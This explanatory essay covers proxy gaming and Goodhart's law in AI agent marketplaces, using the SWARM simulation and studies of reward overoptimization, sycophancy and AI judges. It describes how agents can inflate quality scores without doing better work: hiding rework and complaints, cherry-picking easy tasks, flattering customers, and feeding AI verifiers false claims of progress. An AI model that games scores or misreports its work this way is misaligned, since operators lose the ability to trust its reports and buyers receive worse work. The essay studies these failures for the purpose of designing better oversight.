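# Proxy gaming by strategic agents: when a quality score rises and true quality does not

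## What does it mean to govern agents by a quality score?

Proxy gaming is behaviour that raises a measured score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Schools, police forces and central banks have struggled with it for decades. It now also arises in systems where AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, work for one another. Operators of these systems can rarely check every piece of work, so they rely on a score, and the agents' behaviour comes to depend on it.

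In a marketplace where AI agents do tasks for one another, one agent might pay another to clean a list of customer addresses. The marketplace operator can record that the task closed, how many times the seller redid the work, whether the buyer complained, and whether the buyer came back with another job. It has no record of whether the addresses are now correct. The buyer may not find any errors until months later, if at all.

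True quality is whether an interaction is actually beneficial. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) describes SWARM, a simulated economy of agents in which every interaction has a hidden value of +1 if it is beneficial and −1 if it is harmful. An observable is anything about the interaction that the operator can record. SWARM's five observables are progress on the task, rounds of rework, rejections by a verifier, flags for misuse of tools, and the change in the other party's engagement. A proxy is a score that the operator computes from observables and uses in place of true quality. Governance by observables means rewarding, taxing, freezing or admitting agents according to a proxy. For example, SWARM's operator can charge agents for a share of the harm that the proxy implies and freeze an agent whose running average gets too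 bad.

The operator would do better to use true quality if it were available in time. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives two practical reasons why a proxy falls short of true quality. Decisions have deadlines, so the score cannot include later outcomes, and gathering information costs money. Journal editors have to accept or reject a study before they can know whether it will replicate, and the marketplace operator has to pay the seller this week, before later outcomes are known.

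A strategic agent changes its behaviour in response to how the operator scores it. The change is genuine improvement if it raises the proxy by raising true quality, as when complaints fall because a seller has started to check its work. Gaming raises the proxy but leaves true quality flat or lower. For example, complaints may fall because the seller attaches a confident summary to each job and buyers stop looking for errors. The operator's records show the same fall in complaints in both cases.

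Agents can game a score without lying or breaking rules. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from school admissions. A pupil's success correlates strongly with the number of books in the parents' home, so an admissions office could reasonably use that number to predict success. Parents who know this can fill an attic with books nobody reads and report them truthfully, but their child is no better prepared.

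Gaming is often neglect of whatever the score leaves out. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a model in which true value depends on several features, the proxy counts only some of them, and resources are limited. When the proxy reaches its maximum, every feature it leaves out falls to its lowest possible level, because any effort still going into that feature could go into one that counts.

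Neth's example has two features, x and y, which can stand for the speed and accuracy of a job. True value is x + y, neither feature can go below zero, and the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. A seller at x = y = 3 delivers a true value of 6. If the score counts only speed, the seller does best at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, and true value drops to 4.25. A seller who starts at x = y = 2, well within the budget, ends at the same point, but true value rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25. The harm a proxy does therefore depends on how good the work was beforehand and how far the ignored feature can fall.

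### Goodhart's law

Economists know this problem as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who joined the Bank of England in 1968. Goodhart recounts its origin in a memoir, *Whither Now?*. Research at the Bank had found a stable relation between the money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The relation held for both narrow money and broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits and was the Bank's preferred main gauge. The Bank used the finding to argue against direct limits on lending, since interest rates alone could control the money supply if the relation was stable. A new policy dropped those limits in 1971.

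Within about two years broad money was growing far faster than the relation predicted. Goodhart attributes much of this to the banks, which were now free to compete for deposits and offered rates so high that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed. Critics blamed lax monetary policy instead. But narrow money, which was not the Bank's chosen gauge, kept to its old relation. Goodhart noticed a similar pattern abroad. In most developed countries these relations became unreliable between 1972 and 1974, and the worst breakdown was almost always in the measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

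Goodhart turned this into what the memoir calls a "jocular footnote" in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia credits that paper with the first reference to the law. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) repeats the usual wording, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...".

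*Assessing the impact of planned social change* (Campbell, 1979) makes a broader claim about social indicators such as crime rates and test scores. The more a society bases decisions on an indicator, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second part goes further than Goodhart's claim because it covers damage to the activity as well as to the statistic.

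Campbell's examples include both kinds of damage. In Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains in test scores taught the answers to questions on the final test. Some police forces faced pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, and the sociologist whose fieldwork Campbell drew on believed that many of these confessions were false. The confessions raised the clearance rate and also distorted sentencing, since burglars who admitted to more crimes were punished less. Campbell took this evidence seriously but described it as mostly anecdotal.

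People usually quote the anthropologist Strathern (1997), who wrote in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on the auditing of British universities, that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" once people turn it into their target. Strathern's example was the upper second-class degree, from which an employer learns less about a student the more everyone expects to get one. The quoted sentence doesn't explain how the measure fails.

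### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms that fall under the law. In its set-up, a regulator has a goal G but can act only on a metric M, and keeps only the cases where M reaches some threshold. The marketplace operator does this when it admits only sellers whose score is high enough.

The regressional variant comes from measurement error. If M is G plus random noise, picking the highest values of M also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best.

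In the extremal variant, selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. Someone who used data from ordinary weather to predict wind damage from the gauge's reading would underestimate the damage in a hurricane.

Causal failures happen when the regulator's own intervention changes the relationship. A planner who uses an accurate map of wind speeds to site windmills may put so many in one windy area that they slow the wind there, and the map is then no longer correct.

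The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals. In the standard example, which may be a legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people responded by breeding cobras. People handed in more dead cobras, but the number of live ones also rose. Manheim and Garrabrant also classify Campbell's law as adversarial.

The forum essay *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be much use, and that the original law does not seem to have been about the regressional case. Both points have some force here. Proxy gaming is mostly causal and adversarial at once, and the two labels describe different aspects of the same event. The cobra breeder is an adversary because the breeder wants money and the government wants fewer snakes. The mechanism is causal because breeding raises the count of dead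 cobras without reducing the number of snakes. Likewise, the seller with the confident summaries wants a high score and has found a way to reduce complaints without improving the addresses.

Noise by itself is a different problem, because it does not respond to the score. Suppose true quality and measurement error both follow a normal distribution around zero with the same spread. Then the expected quality of a job is half its score. An operator who knows this can estimate quality by halving each score, and a higher score still means better work on average. This is why *Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat and advises readers to "just use Bayes". Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the gap between score and quality never goes away entirely, but the operator can estimate it.

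That reassurance depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the same equation with other kinds of error. With normally distributed errors, they found only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. When huge errors are more common than huge differences in true quality (technically, when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of true quality), the correlation between score and quality turns negative among the top scores. Selecting only the highest scores can then do harm even if no agent has reacted to the score.

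Gaming adds an error that depends on the scoring rule itself. Hennessy and Goodhart model a statistician who fits a prediction formula to honest data and publishes it. People scored later can alter their inputs, at a cost. Suppose the formula gives one input a weight β, and shifting that input by an amount a costs (c/2)a², where c sets how steep the cost is. The best shift is then a = β/c, which raises the person's prediction by β²/c. The real outcome depends on the unaltered input, so it does not change. With β = 0.5 and c = 1, everyone's prediction rises by 0.25.

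Averaging over more people removes noise but not this error, because everyone shifts in the direction that helps them. The error is also largest for the inputs with the most weight. In this simple model, the statistician knows the cost of manipulation and can subtract the shift from every prediction. But Hennessy and Goodhart point to related work by Frankel and Kartik in which people differ from one another and the bias cannot be eliminated.

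### Strategic behaviour without intention

An agent's behaviour can come to track a quality score without the agent planning it, although the word "strategic" suggests a plan. The first way is through training. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, so that behaviour with high predicted ratings becomes more common. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes how this can raise the score without improving the answers. If long answers tend to be good because informative answers are long, the reward model may treat length as a sign of quality. Training against it then produces longer answers that are no better, without anyone aiming at length. Gao and colleagues distinguished this from the adversarial case, in which a model actively manipulates its score.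 They judged the models in their experiments too weak to do that, but thought it entirely plausible that later systems would.

An agent that edits itself can reach the same result by trial and error. If it rewrites its own instructions or settings and keeps any change that lowers its costs without making it fail a test, its behaviour will drift towards whatever the tests miss. Aiersilan and Savitt report a simulated agent that repeatedly optimised itself to cut costs. It kept passing every pass-or-fail check as the quality of its output declined.

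Selection can raise a quality score without raising true quality, even if no individual ever changes. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulated a population of laboratories and found that incentives to publish more can lower the quality of research and raise the rate of false discoveries. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* says the model concerns the effect of incentives "irrespective of individual researchers' intentions". According to *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, the process needs only that successful scientists pass on their methods, that jobs are scarce, and that success in getting one correlates with numbers that less rigorous work can inflate.

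The marketplace meets similar conditions. Suppose half the sellers check their work, half skip checking and finish sooner, and none ever changes its habits. If speed raises the score and buyers seldom notice errors, an operator who removes the lowest-scoring sellers each month will mostly remove the careful ones. The average score rises while average quality falls. Screening sellers for dishonesty would not help, because none of them is trying to deceive anyone.

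## How can an agent raise the score without doing better work?

Aiersilan and Savitt built a simulated economy called SWARM (System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent systems). Its scoring rule is short enough to calculate by hand how much an agent gains by changing each observable, whether or not its work improves.

### How SWARM scores an interaction

SWARM combines the observables into a raw score, v̂, as an estimate of an interaction's hidden value v (+1 or −1):

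v̂ = 0.4 × task progress + 0.2 × rework term + 0.2 × verifier term + 0.2 × engagement

The rework term is +1 if a job needed no rework, and it falls with each round of rework. The verifier term works the same way for rejections and for flags of tool misuse. The decay factors, which set how fast these terms fall, are 0.3 for rework, 0.4 for rejections and 0.5 for misuse flags. Engagement is zero if the other party's involvement stays the same and positive if it grows. The raw score runs from −1 to +1.

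A logistic curve then turns v̂ into the soft label p, the estimated probability that the interaction is beneficial:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2v̂))

A raw score of zero gives p = 0.50. The best possible raw score gives only 0.88 and the worst gives 0.12, so even a flawless job counts as having a 12% chance of being harmful.

After this step SWARM works with p alone. The package page for *SWARM* draws the sequence as a pipeline from observables to v̂, from v̂ to p, and from p to payoffs and metrics. The measured surplus of an interaction, meaning the value it creates for the two parties together, is

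S = p·s⁺ − (1 − p)·s⁻

where s⁺ is the gain from a beneficial interaction and s⁻ the loss from a harmful one. The measured harm to everyone else is

E = (1 − p)·h

where h is the damage that a harmful interaction does. A seller who receives a payment τ and a share 1 − θ of the surplus then has the payoff

π = (1 − θ)·S + τ − C − ρ·E + w·r

Here C covers taxes and penalties, ρ is the fraction of the harm the seller bears, r is the seller's reputation and w is its weight. The buyer's payoff has the same form, but with the share θ and with the payment subtracted.

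Two statistics describe the whole market. Measured toxicity is the average of 1 − p over accepted interactions. The quality gap is the average p of accepted interactions minus the average p of rejected ones, so a negative gap means accepted interactions are worse on average than rejected ones.

Most of the operator's controls act on these figures. The harm charge is the term ρ·E, and the freeze, which SWARM calls a circuit breaker, applies once an agent's recent measured toxicity passes a threshold. A transaction tax takes a percentage of the payoff. Reputation shrinks by a fixed fraction each round, so agents have to keep earning it. The project page for *SWARM* also lists random audits, deposits that agents lose if they behave badly, and a detector for pairs of agents that seem to coordinate in exploiting others.

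### A higher score for no work

Suppose a seller in the address-cleaning marketplace does none of the work. The buyer sends the job back once, the verifier rejects it once, and engagement is neutral. The rework and verifier terms together add zero, so v̂ = 0 and p = 0.50.

Next time the seller keeps the rework and the rejection off the record and is so agreeable that engagement rises to 0.9. Both terms are now +1:

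v̂ = 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

This gives p = 0.76, although the addresses are no cleaner than before.

A seller who does the job perfectly but has one rework and one rejection on record gets v̂ = 0.4 and p = 0.69. With neither on record, the same seller gets v̂ = 0.8 and p = 0.83. The idle seller therefore beats a seller who did the whole job but needed two attempts, and comes close to one who got everything right the first time.

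Most of the idle seller's gain comes from the clean record. With no rework, no rejection and neutral engagement, a job on which nobody did anything scores 0.69, the same as the perfect job with two blemishes. The formula counts the absence of a complaint as evidence of quality, so a job that nobody looked at gets the same credit as one that a verifier checked and passed.

Payoffs rise with the score. With s⁺ = 2 and s⁻ = 1, the values in SWARM's baseline scenario, measured surplus rises from 0.50 to 1.28. With h = 2, measured harm falls from 1.00 to 0.48. If the two parties split the surplus equally and the seller bears half the harm, the seller's payoff before payment, fees and reputation rises from −0.25 to +0.40. The buyer's recorded payoff also rises because it depends on the same p, even though a real buyer would have paid for a list full of errors.

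### What the operator sees

The definition of p depends on the hidden value v, but the formulas for payoffs, measured toxicity and the quality gap use only p. An agent that inflates p therefore improves all of these figures at once, so the operator cannot use one to check another.

In a hypothetical month, the market accepts 100 jobs. Sixty are good jobs with p = 0.742, and forty are harmful jobs with p = 0.50 from idle sellers. It rejects another twenty jobs with p = 0.50, half of which would have been beneficial. The next month is identical except that the idle sellers have learned to score p = 0.76.

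| | First month, measured | Second month, measured | Actual, both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.355 | 0.250 | 0.400 |
| Quality gap | 0.145 | 0.250 | 0.100 |
| Total surplus | 93.6 | 124.9 | 80 |
| Total harm | 71.0 | 50.1 | 80 |

To the operator, the market looks safer, richer and better at turning away bad work. SWARM's project page lists measured toxicity above 0.3 as a sign of "serious problems", and this market has just dropped below that line. The circuit breaker would also fail to catch the idle sellers. In SWARM's strict scenario, it freezes agents at a measured toxicity of 0.35, but the idle sellers' figure fell from 0.50 in the first month to 0.24 in the second.

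Total welfare can mislead even if p is accurate. The project page reports that populations with only 20% honest agents reached 55% higher welfare than fully honest ones, and describes this as a measurement artifact that disappears once ρ is at least 0.5. The likely reason is that the payoff formula counts harm only in proportion to ρ, so at ρ = 0 no agent's payoff includes the damage to outsiders. When Aiersilan and Savitt raised ρ from 0 to 1 in their own experiments, welfare fell from 262 to −67 while measured toxicity stayed at 0.315.

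### The deceptive agent and the choice of weights

The idle seller closely resembles the "deceptive" agent, one of the types built into Aiersilan and Savitt's SWARM, which makes almost no task progress, keeps its rework count artificially low and generates high engagement. SWARM's honest agent averages 0.8 on task progress, with rework and rejections close to zero. An "opportunistic" agent falls between the two, averaging 0.4 on task progress, with wide variation and about one round of rework per job. Other types try to do damage, trade only with partners they trust, or aim for scores just on the permitted side of a threshold.

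The honest agents' average score is p = 0.742. A deceptive agent that avoided rejections and reached an engagement of 0.9 would score slightly more, 0.76. An agent with task progress of 0.8, a clean record and neutral engagement would score 0.81. Honest agents presumably average less than that because they sometimes have rework, rejections or unenthusiastic customers, and they leave these on the record.

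SWARM's package page uses "deceptive" differently, for an agent that builds trust through honest behaviour and then exploits it. That agent deserves its early scores, so the scoring formula is not at fault until the agent starts exploiting that trust.

Aiersilan and Savitt compared the average p of honest and adversarial agents under three sets of weights and concluded that the ranking is robust to the choice of weights. Their adversarial agents openly try to cause harm, with negative task progress and many rejections, so almost any weighting would rank them last. The comparison leaves out deceptive agents. The last column of the table below adds p, calculated from the formula, for the idle seller with the clean record and engagement of 0.9.

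| Weights (task, rework, verifier, engagement) | Honest agents, reported | Adversarial agents, reported | Idle seller, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.681 | 0.150 | 0.81 |
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.742 | 0.098 | 0.76 |
| 0.80, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.865 | 0.034 | 0.59 |

The weights matter a great deal once agents manage their records. The idle seller finishes far ahead of the average honest agent with equal weights, but far behind with a heavy weight on task progress. The reported averages also need some caution, because the formula cannot produce a p below 0.12, so the figures of 0.098 and 0.034 cannot have come from the rule as described.

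Putting a heavy weight on task progress helps only as long as progress is hard to fake. In a real marketplace, the operator may know only that the seller marked the job as finished. Under the heavy weighting, an idle seller who falsely marks a job as complete raises their score from 0.59 to 0.88. Under the standard weights, the same lie raises it from 0.76 to 0.88. The extra weight therefore more than doubles the score gain from the lie. Similarly, in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, the largest weights attract the largest manipulation.

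### What SWARM cannot establish

Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that the mapping from observables to p, a score between 0 and 1, is uncalibrated. If p were calibrated, 76% of the interactions with a score of 0.76 would turn out to be beneficial. Nobody has checked this for SWARM, so p may not behave like a probability. The two authors call for comparing it with a large set of human-labelled cases.

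Calibrating the score would not fix this permanently, because calibration reflects the mix of jobs in the sample. Suppose an operator checks 100 past jobs that scored 0.76 and finds that 76 were beneficial. If idle sellers then bring in 100 harmful jobs with the same score, the share of beneficial jobs at that score drops to 38%, but the operator's formula and calibration record stay the same.

SWARM also reports that its main experiments use mostly scripted agents, which treat taxes and freezes as penalties but cannot adapt to them. The deceptive agent inflates its score because it is scripted to. SWARM therefore shows that its formula rewards inflation, but not how quickly real agents would discover this or how much they would inflate their scores.

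Aiersilan and Savitt also ran smaller tests with language models. Agents based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had an average p of about 0.75, close to that of the scripted agents. Aiersilan and Savitt take this as a sign that the scoring carries over to such agents. But without a separate check on the agents' work, similar scores don't show that the work was equally good.

In a test with Claude models, agents explicitly instructed to be safe scored marginally worse on toxicity. The scorer rated their cautious language as uncooperative. None of the 19 statistical comparisons in that set of experiments was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, so the difference may be noise. Even so, a scorer that reacts to tone can penalise an agent for raising a legitimate concern.

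### Hiding complaints

Outside a simulation, agents can raise their scores in several ways, each acting on different inputs. The most direct is to reduce the number of problems recorded, which improves the rework and verifier terms without changing the work. A seller can settle disputes in private messages, make the complaint form hard to find, or describe every setback as trivial.

An agent can raise its score by playing down problems, as an experiment in *Gaming the Judge* (2026) shows. Two AI agents based on the same model carried out 50 web tasks such as booking and shopping. One was told to report the difficulties it met, and the other to sound confident and present any difficulty as minor. The agents succeeded about equally often. Two other AI models then judged them from their actions, written reasoning and screenshots. These judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate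 by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points.

The instructions could also have changed what the agents did, so the experiment is not a clean test of presentation. But the success rates were nearly equal, so the confident agent probably didn't do better work. The result also suggests that candor can lower an agent's score. If an operator rewards clean records, a seller who logs each correction looks worse than one who makes the same corrections without logging them, or one who makes none.

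### Picking easy cases

A seller can also improve its record by turning down difficult jobs. SWARM's package page lists "cherry-picks tasks" as a behavior of its opportunistic agents. This raises task progress and lowers rework and rejections without requiring any false entries in the record.

Suppose half of a seller's jobs are easy and half are hard, and it succeeds at 95% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. If it refuses all the hard jobs, its overall success rate rises from 82.5% to 95% with no change in skill. Measured toxicity averages only over accepted interactions, so it leaves out customers whom nobody would serve.

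The best evidence for this route comes from heart surgery. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass operations, by hospital and by surgeon. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but they could adjust only for what was in their data, and a surgeon who examines a patient often knows more. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) examined whether these "report cards" had led surgeons to choose healthier patients.

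Earlier studies of New York had found large improvements, but they looked only at patients who had the operation. If surgeons turn away the sickest patients, deaths among those they operate on will fall even if more people die overall. Dranove and colleagues avoided this problem by also following elderly patients hospitalized for a heart attack, whether or not they later had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little chance to select these patients. The study compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere from 1987 to 1994.

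Bypass surgery shifted from sicker patients to healthier ones. The total number of operations rose, costs went up, and health outcomes got worse, particularly for the sicker patients. The report cards had one clear benefit, a better match between patients and hospitals, but the study found that they did more harm than good, at least in the short run. This conclusion assumes that no other change affecting heart patients in the two states coincided with the report cards.

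Surveys of doctors have produced mixed results. Dranove and colleagues cite one in which 63% of heart surgeons reported that they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery because of the report cards, and 59% of cardiologists reported more difficulty finding surgeons for severely ill patients. Other surveys suggested that report cards had little effect on decisions. The hospital data are stronger evidence here because they record what surgeons did.

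Turning down hard jobs raises true quality across the market when a seller leaves work it would do badly to a more capable seller. Some of the improved matching in New York and Pennsylvania was of this kind. Turning down a job is gaming if the job then goes undone or goes to someone worse, but the first seller's record does not show what happened to the job.

### Pleasing the other party

Engagement rises when the customer enjoys the exchange, comes back or asks for more. Good work and flattery both have this effect. Research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users and flatter them, gives some idea of how far engagement can diverge from the quality of the work.

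In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic system received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. SWARM's engagement term would count their wish to keep talking as a sign of quality.

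Direct ratings have the same weakness. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers, even though such answers can make users' judgment worse. An operator who replaced engagement with a customer rating would still be partly rewarding agreement.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured accuracy and approval for the same assistants. They gave one model four personas: a baseline with no special instructions, an objective one told to put accuracy before agreement, and two sycophantic ones, one mild and one strong. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to abandon its answers to factual questions. The objective persona was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic persona 8.7%.

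About 400 people then used the assistants, half to discuss policy questions and half to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the objective persona, which had resisted pressure best, as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Final email quality did not differ significantly between the personas, so the higher ratings did not correspond to better emails.

In the same experiment, neither sycophantic persona got significantly better ratings than the baseline, which was already quite agreeable. So a blunt agent may gain a lot by becoming pleasant, but one that is already pleasant may gain little by flattering more.

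Flattery does not always go with bad advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that an ordinary language model was measurably sycophantic, but that people who consulted it still made more accurate choices on average when there was a correct answer. The experiment also found little evidence that users' choices or market forces push models towards more harmful flattery. High engagement can therefore accompany work that is useful overall. An agent can game engagement when a correction would annoy the customer and a wrong answer would please them.

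### Influencing the verifier

Finally, an agent can influence whoever checks its work. In a market of AI agents, the verifier is often another AI model. It may read the agent's own account of what it did, and the agent can write that account to affect the verdict.

The main experiment in *Gaming the Judge* isolates the effect of an agent's written reasoning on a judge's verdict. It used 800 records of AI agents working on web tasks, with nine AI models as judges. Each record contained the agent's actions, what appeared on the screen, and the agent's written reasoning. The experiment changed only the reasoning, so any change in the verdict had to come from that.

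False claims of progress had the largest effect. With two of the judges, they raised the share of failed tasks that passed by 20 to 30 percentage points. More confident language with no new claims added 5 to 10 points. A judge's accuracy on the original records poorly predicted how well it resisted the altered ones, so an operator cannot assume that a verifier with a good track record is hard to influence.

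Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning helped only partly. With the warning, the increase in wrongly passed tasks fell from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and from 7.5 points to 3 for two stronger models. Judges that are harder to fool also tend to miss more of the real successes. All nine judges date from 2025 or earlier, and those better at reading screenshots were fooled less, so current models may well do better than these figures suggest.

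A false message can mislead a verifier that runs its own checks. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that inspected an agent's files and found them correctly sorted. When the same judge also received a false message that a domain expert had confirmed the agent's failure, it saw the same correct files but invented an objection about where they were stored and failed the agent. The message made the verdict worse, so an agent seeking to benefit would need one that improved its own verdict or worsened a competitor's.

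Verifiers also make mistakes when no one is trying to fool them. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), an AI agent repeatedly changed a web page, and a stronger model judged each change. The judge had the full text of the changes and its own past verdicts, but not the measured effect on conversion, the share of visitors who took the step the page was meant to encourage. Although it was instructed to demand evidence and reject by default, it approved a polished new header and a list of benefits, after which conversion fell. It also rejected 37.5% of the real improvements. An agent that learned from those verdicts would learn to make changes the judge approves, whether or not they improve conversion.

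Human verifiers may also depend on the people they check. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential had to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the auditors' readings with independent ones taken at the same places. Under this system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Audits often sold for less than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors probably didn't take them.

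For a random half of the 473 plants, Duflo and colleagues assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. An independent agency rechecked some of the readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Auditors who worked under both the old and new arrangements at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants that did not choose or pay them.

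## When does gaming pay better than improving?

Hiding complaints, refusing hard jobs and flattering customers take effort, and so does improving the work. How an agent divides its effort between gaming the score and improving its work depends on how many points each adds, how difficult each is, and whether doing more of one makes the other harder.

### A model with two kinds of effort

Suppose an agent chooses real effort e and gaming effort g, neither below zero. True quality equals e. The proxy is a·e + b·g, where a is the number of points per unit of real effort and b is the number per unit of gaming effort. The agent receives a reward of β per point. In SWARM, hiding one rework and one rejection raises the raw score as much as doing the whole job. If hiding them takes half as much effort as the job, b is twice a.

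If the two kinds of effort have separate costs, e²/2 and g²/2, the agent raises each one until the next unit costs as much as it earns. That gives e = βa and g = βb. With a = 1, b = 2 and β = 1, quality is 1 and the proxy is 5, and gaming contributes four fifths of the proxy. A unit of gaming earns twice as much as a unit of work, but some work is still worth its cost, so the agent does both. Doubling the reward doubles quality to 2 and the proxy to 10. Separate costs might fit a seller that uses one program to clean addresses and another to write flattering summaries.

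The extra quality may still be worth less than the agent spends on work and gaming combined. At β = 1, the agent spends 0.5 on work and 2 on gaming. If a unit of quality is worth 1, the operator and the agent together lose 1.5. The value left after costs peaks at 0.1, when β = 0.2. An operator who could pay for quality directly would get 0.5.

Now suppose both kinds of effort draw on the same limited time or computing power, so that the cost is (e + g)²/2. A unit of effort costs the same wherever it goes, so the agent puts all of it where it earns more points. With the same numbers, e = 0 and g = 2. The proxy is 4 and quality is 0. If a were larger than b, all the effort would go into work. The size of the reward decides how hard this agent tries, but only a and b decide at what. (A penalty for gaming works by lowering b.)

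### When quality rises, stays flat or falls

In both versions quality starts at zero, so it cannot fall. Many agents do some good work without a reward, out of professional pride or because of their training. Suppose the agent values each unit of quality at m for its own sake, and that its cost is e²/2 + g²/2 + k·e·g. Setting k = 0 gives separate costs and k = 1 gives the shared cost. As long as the agent does some of each activity and k is below 1,

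e = [m + β(a − kb)] / (1 − k²)

A stronger reward raises real effort directly, through a, but also lowers it through kb, because the extra gaming makes real work harder. Once gaming has begun, quality rises with the reward if a is greater than kb and falls if a is smaller. The table shows quality, with the proxy in brackets, for m = 1, a = 1 and b = 2.

| Overlap in costs (k) | No reward | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
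|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (1) | 1.5 (3.5) | 3 (11) |
| 0.5 | 1 (1) | 1.33 (2) | 1.33 (8) |
| 0.8 | 1 (1) | 1.5 (1.5) | 0 (8) |
| 1 | 1 (1) | 1.5 (1.5) | 0 (8) |

A small reward improves quality in every row. With fully shared costs, quality rises toward 2 as β approaches 1. Just past β = 1, the agent switches entirely to gaming, so quality drops to zero while the proxy jumps from 2 to 4. An operator who watches only the proxy would mistake this for a large improvement.

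Quality stays exactly flat in only three cases. The first is a = kb, where the two effects of the reward cancel, as in the second row once β passes one third. This case includes an agent with separate costs whose real effort adds nothing to the score. In the second, quality has already reached zero, as with the idle seller. In the third, the agent cannot change its real effort. Otherwise, gaming comes with some change in quality, which can be an improvement.

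### Why weaker incentives can be better

Economists have studied this trade-off since Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) published *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model an employer cares about several tasks but can measure only some of them. Their leading example is a teacher who teaches basic skills, which tests measure, and higher-order thinking, which they don't. If the test is free of noise and the teacher does some of both, the best bonus per point is

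B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other, and C₂₂ is the rate at which the marginal cost of the unmeasured task rises as the teacher does more of it. With B₁ = B₂ = C₂₂ = 1, the best bonus is 1 if C₁₂ = 0 and 0.5 if C₁₂ = 0.5. If C₁₂ stays at 0.5 and B₂ rises to 3, the formula gives −0.5, which is a fine for good test results. A teacher who can lower test results at no cost would do so to avoid the fine, so the best bonus can then be zero even though the test is perfectly accurate.

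In Holmstrom and Milgrom's first proposition, a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful, and a job done with no care is worth nothing. Because the contractor can shift effort freely between the two, any bonus for finishing on time draws all the effort away from care. A fixed wage is therefore best, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

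The result depends on the contractor's willingness to do some work without a bonus. The marketplace operator faces the same limit, because a flat fee per job gets careful work from sellers with some motive of their own but nothing from a seller with m = 0.

Some patterns in business fit the theory, though they could have other causes. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of electronics firms in which difficulty in measuring individual sales best predicted that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead of independent representatives. The theory predicts lower commissions for employed staff. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite fast-food chains, where franchise owners kept at least 90% of extra sales while managers of company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentive pay.

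An operator can also keep strong rewards and change the job or the agent. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another. *Misaligned agents* (Chaigneau, 2026) shows that firms do best when they hire managers who care more than the firm does about whatever it measures poorly, and give them strong incentives for the rest. In the model above, with fully shared costs, the agent switches to gaming at β = m/(b − a), so an agent with three times the motive can face three times the reward before it switches.

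### Distortion as an angle

Noise and misalignment are different faults in a measure. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) showed that paying for something other than the employer's real objective generally gives imperfect incentives, even if the agent is indifferent to risk. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) described performance measures by two numbers, one for distortion and one for risk.

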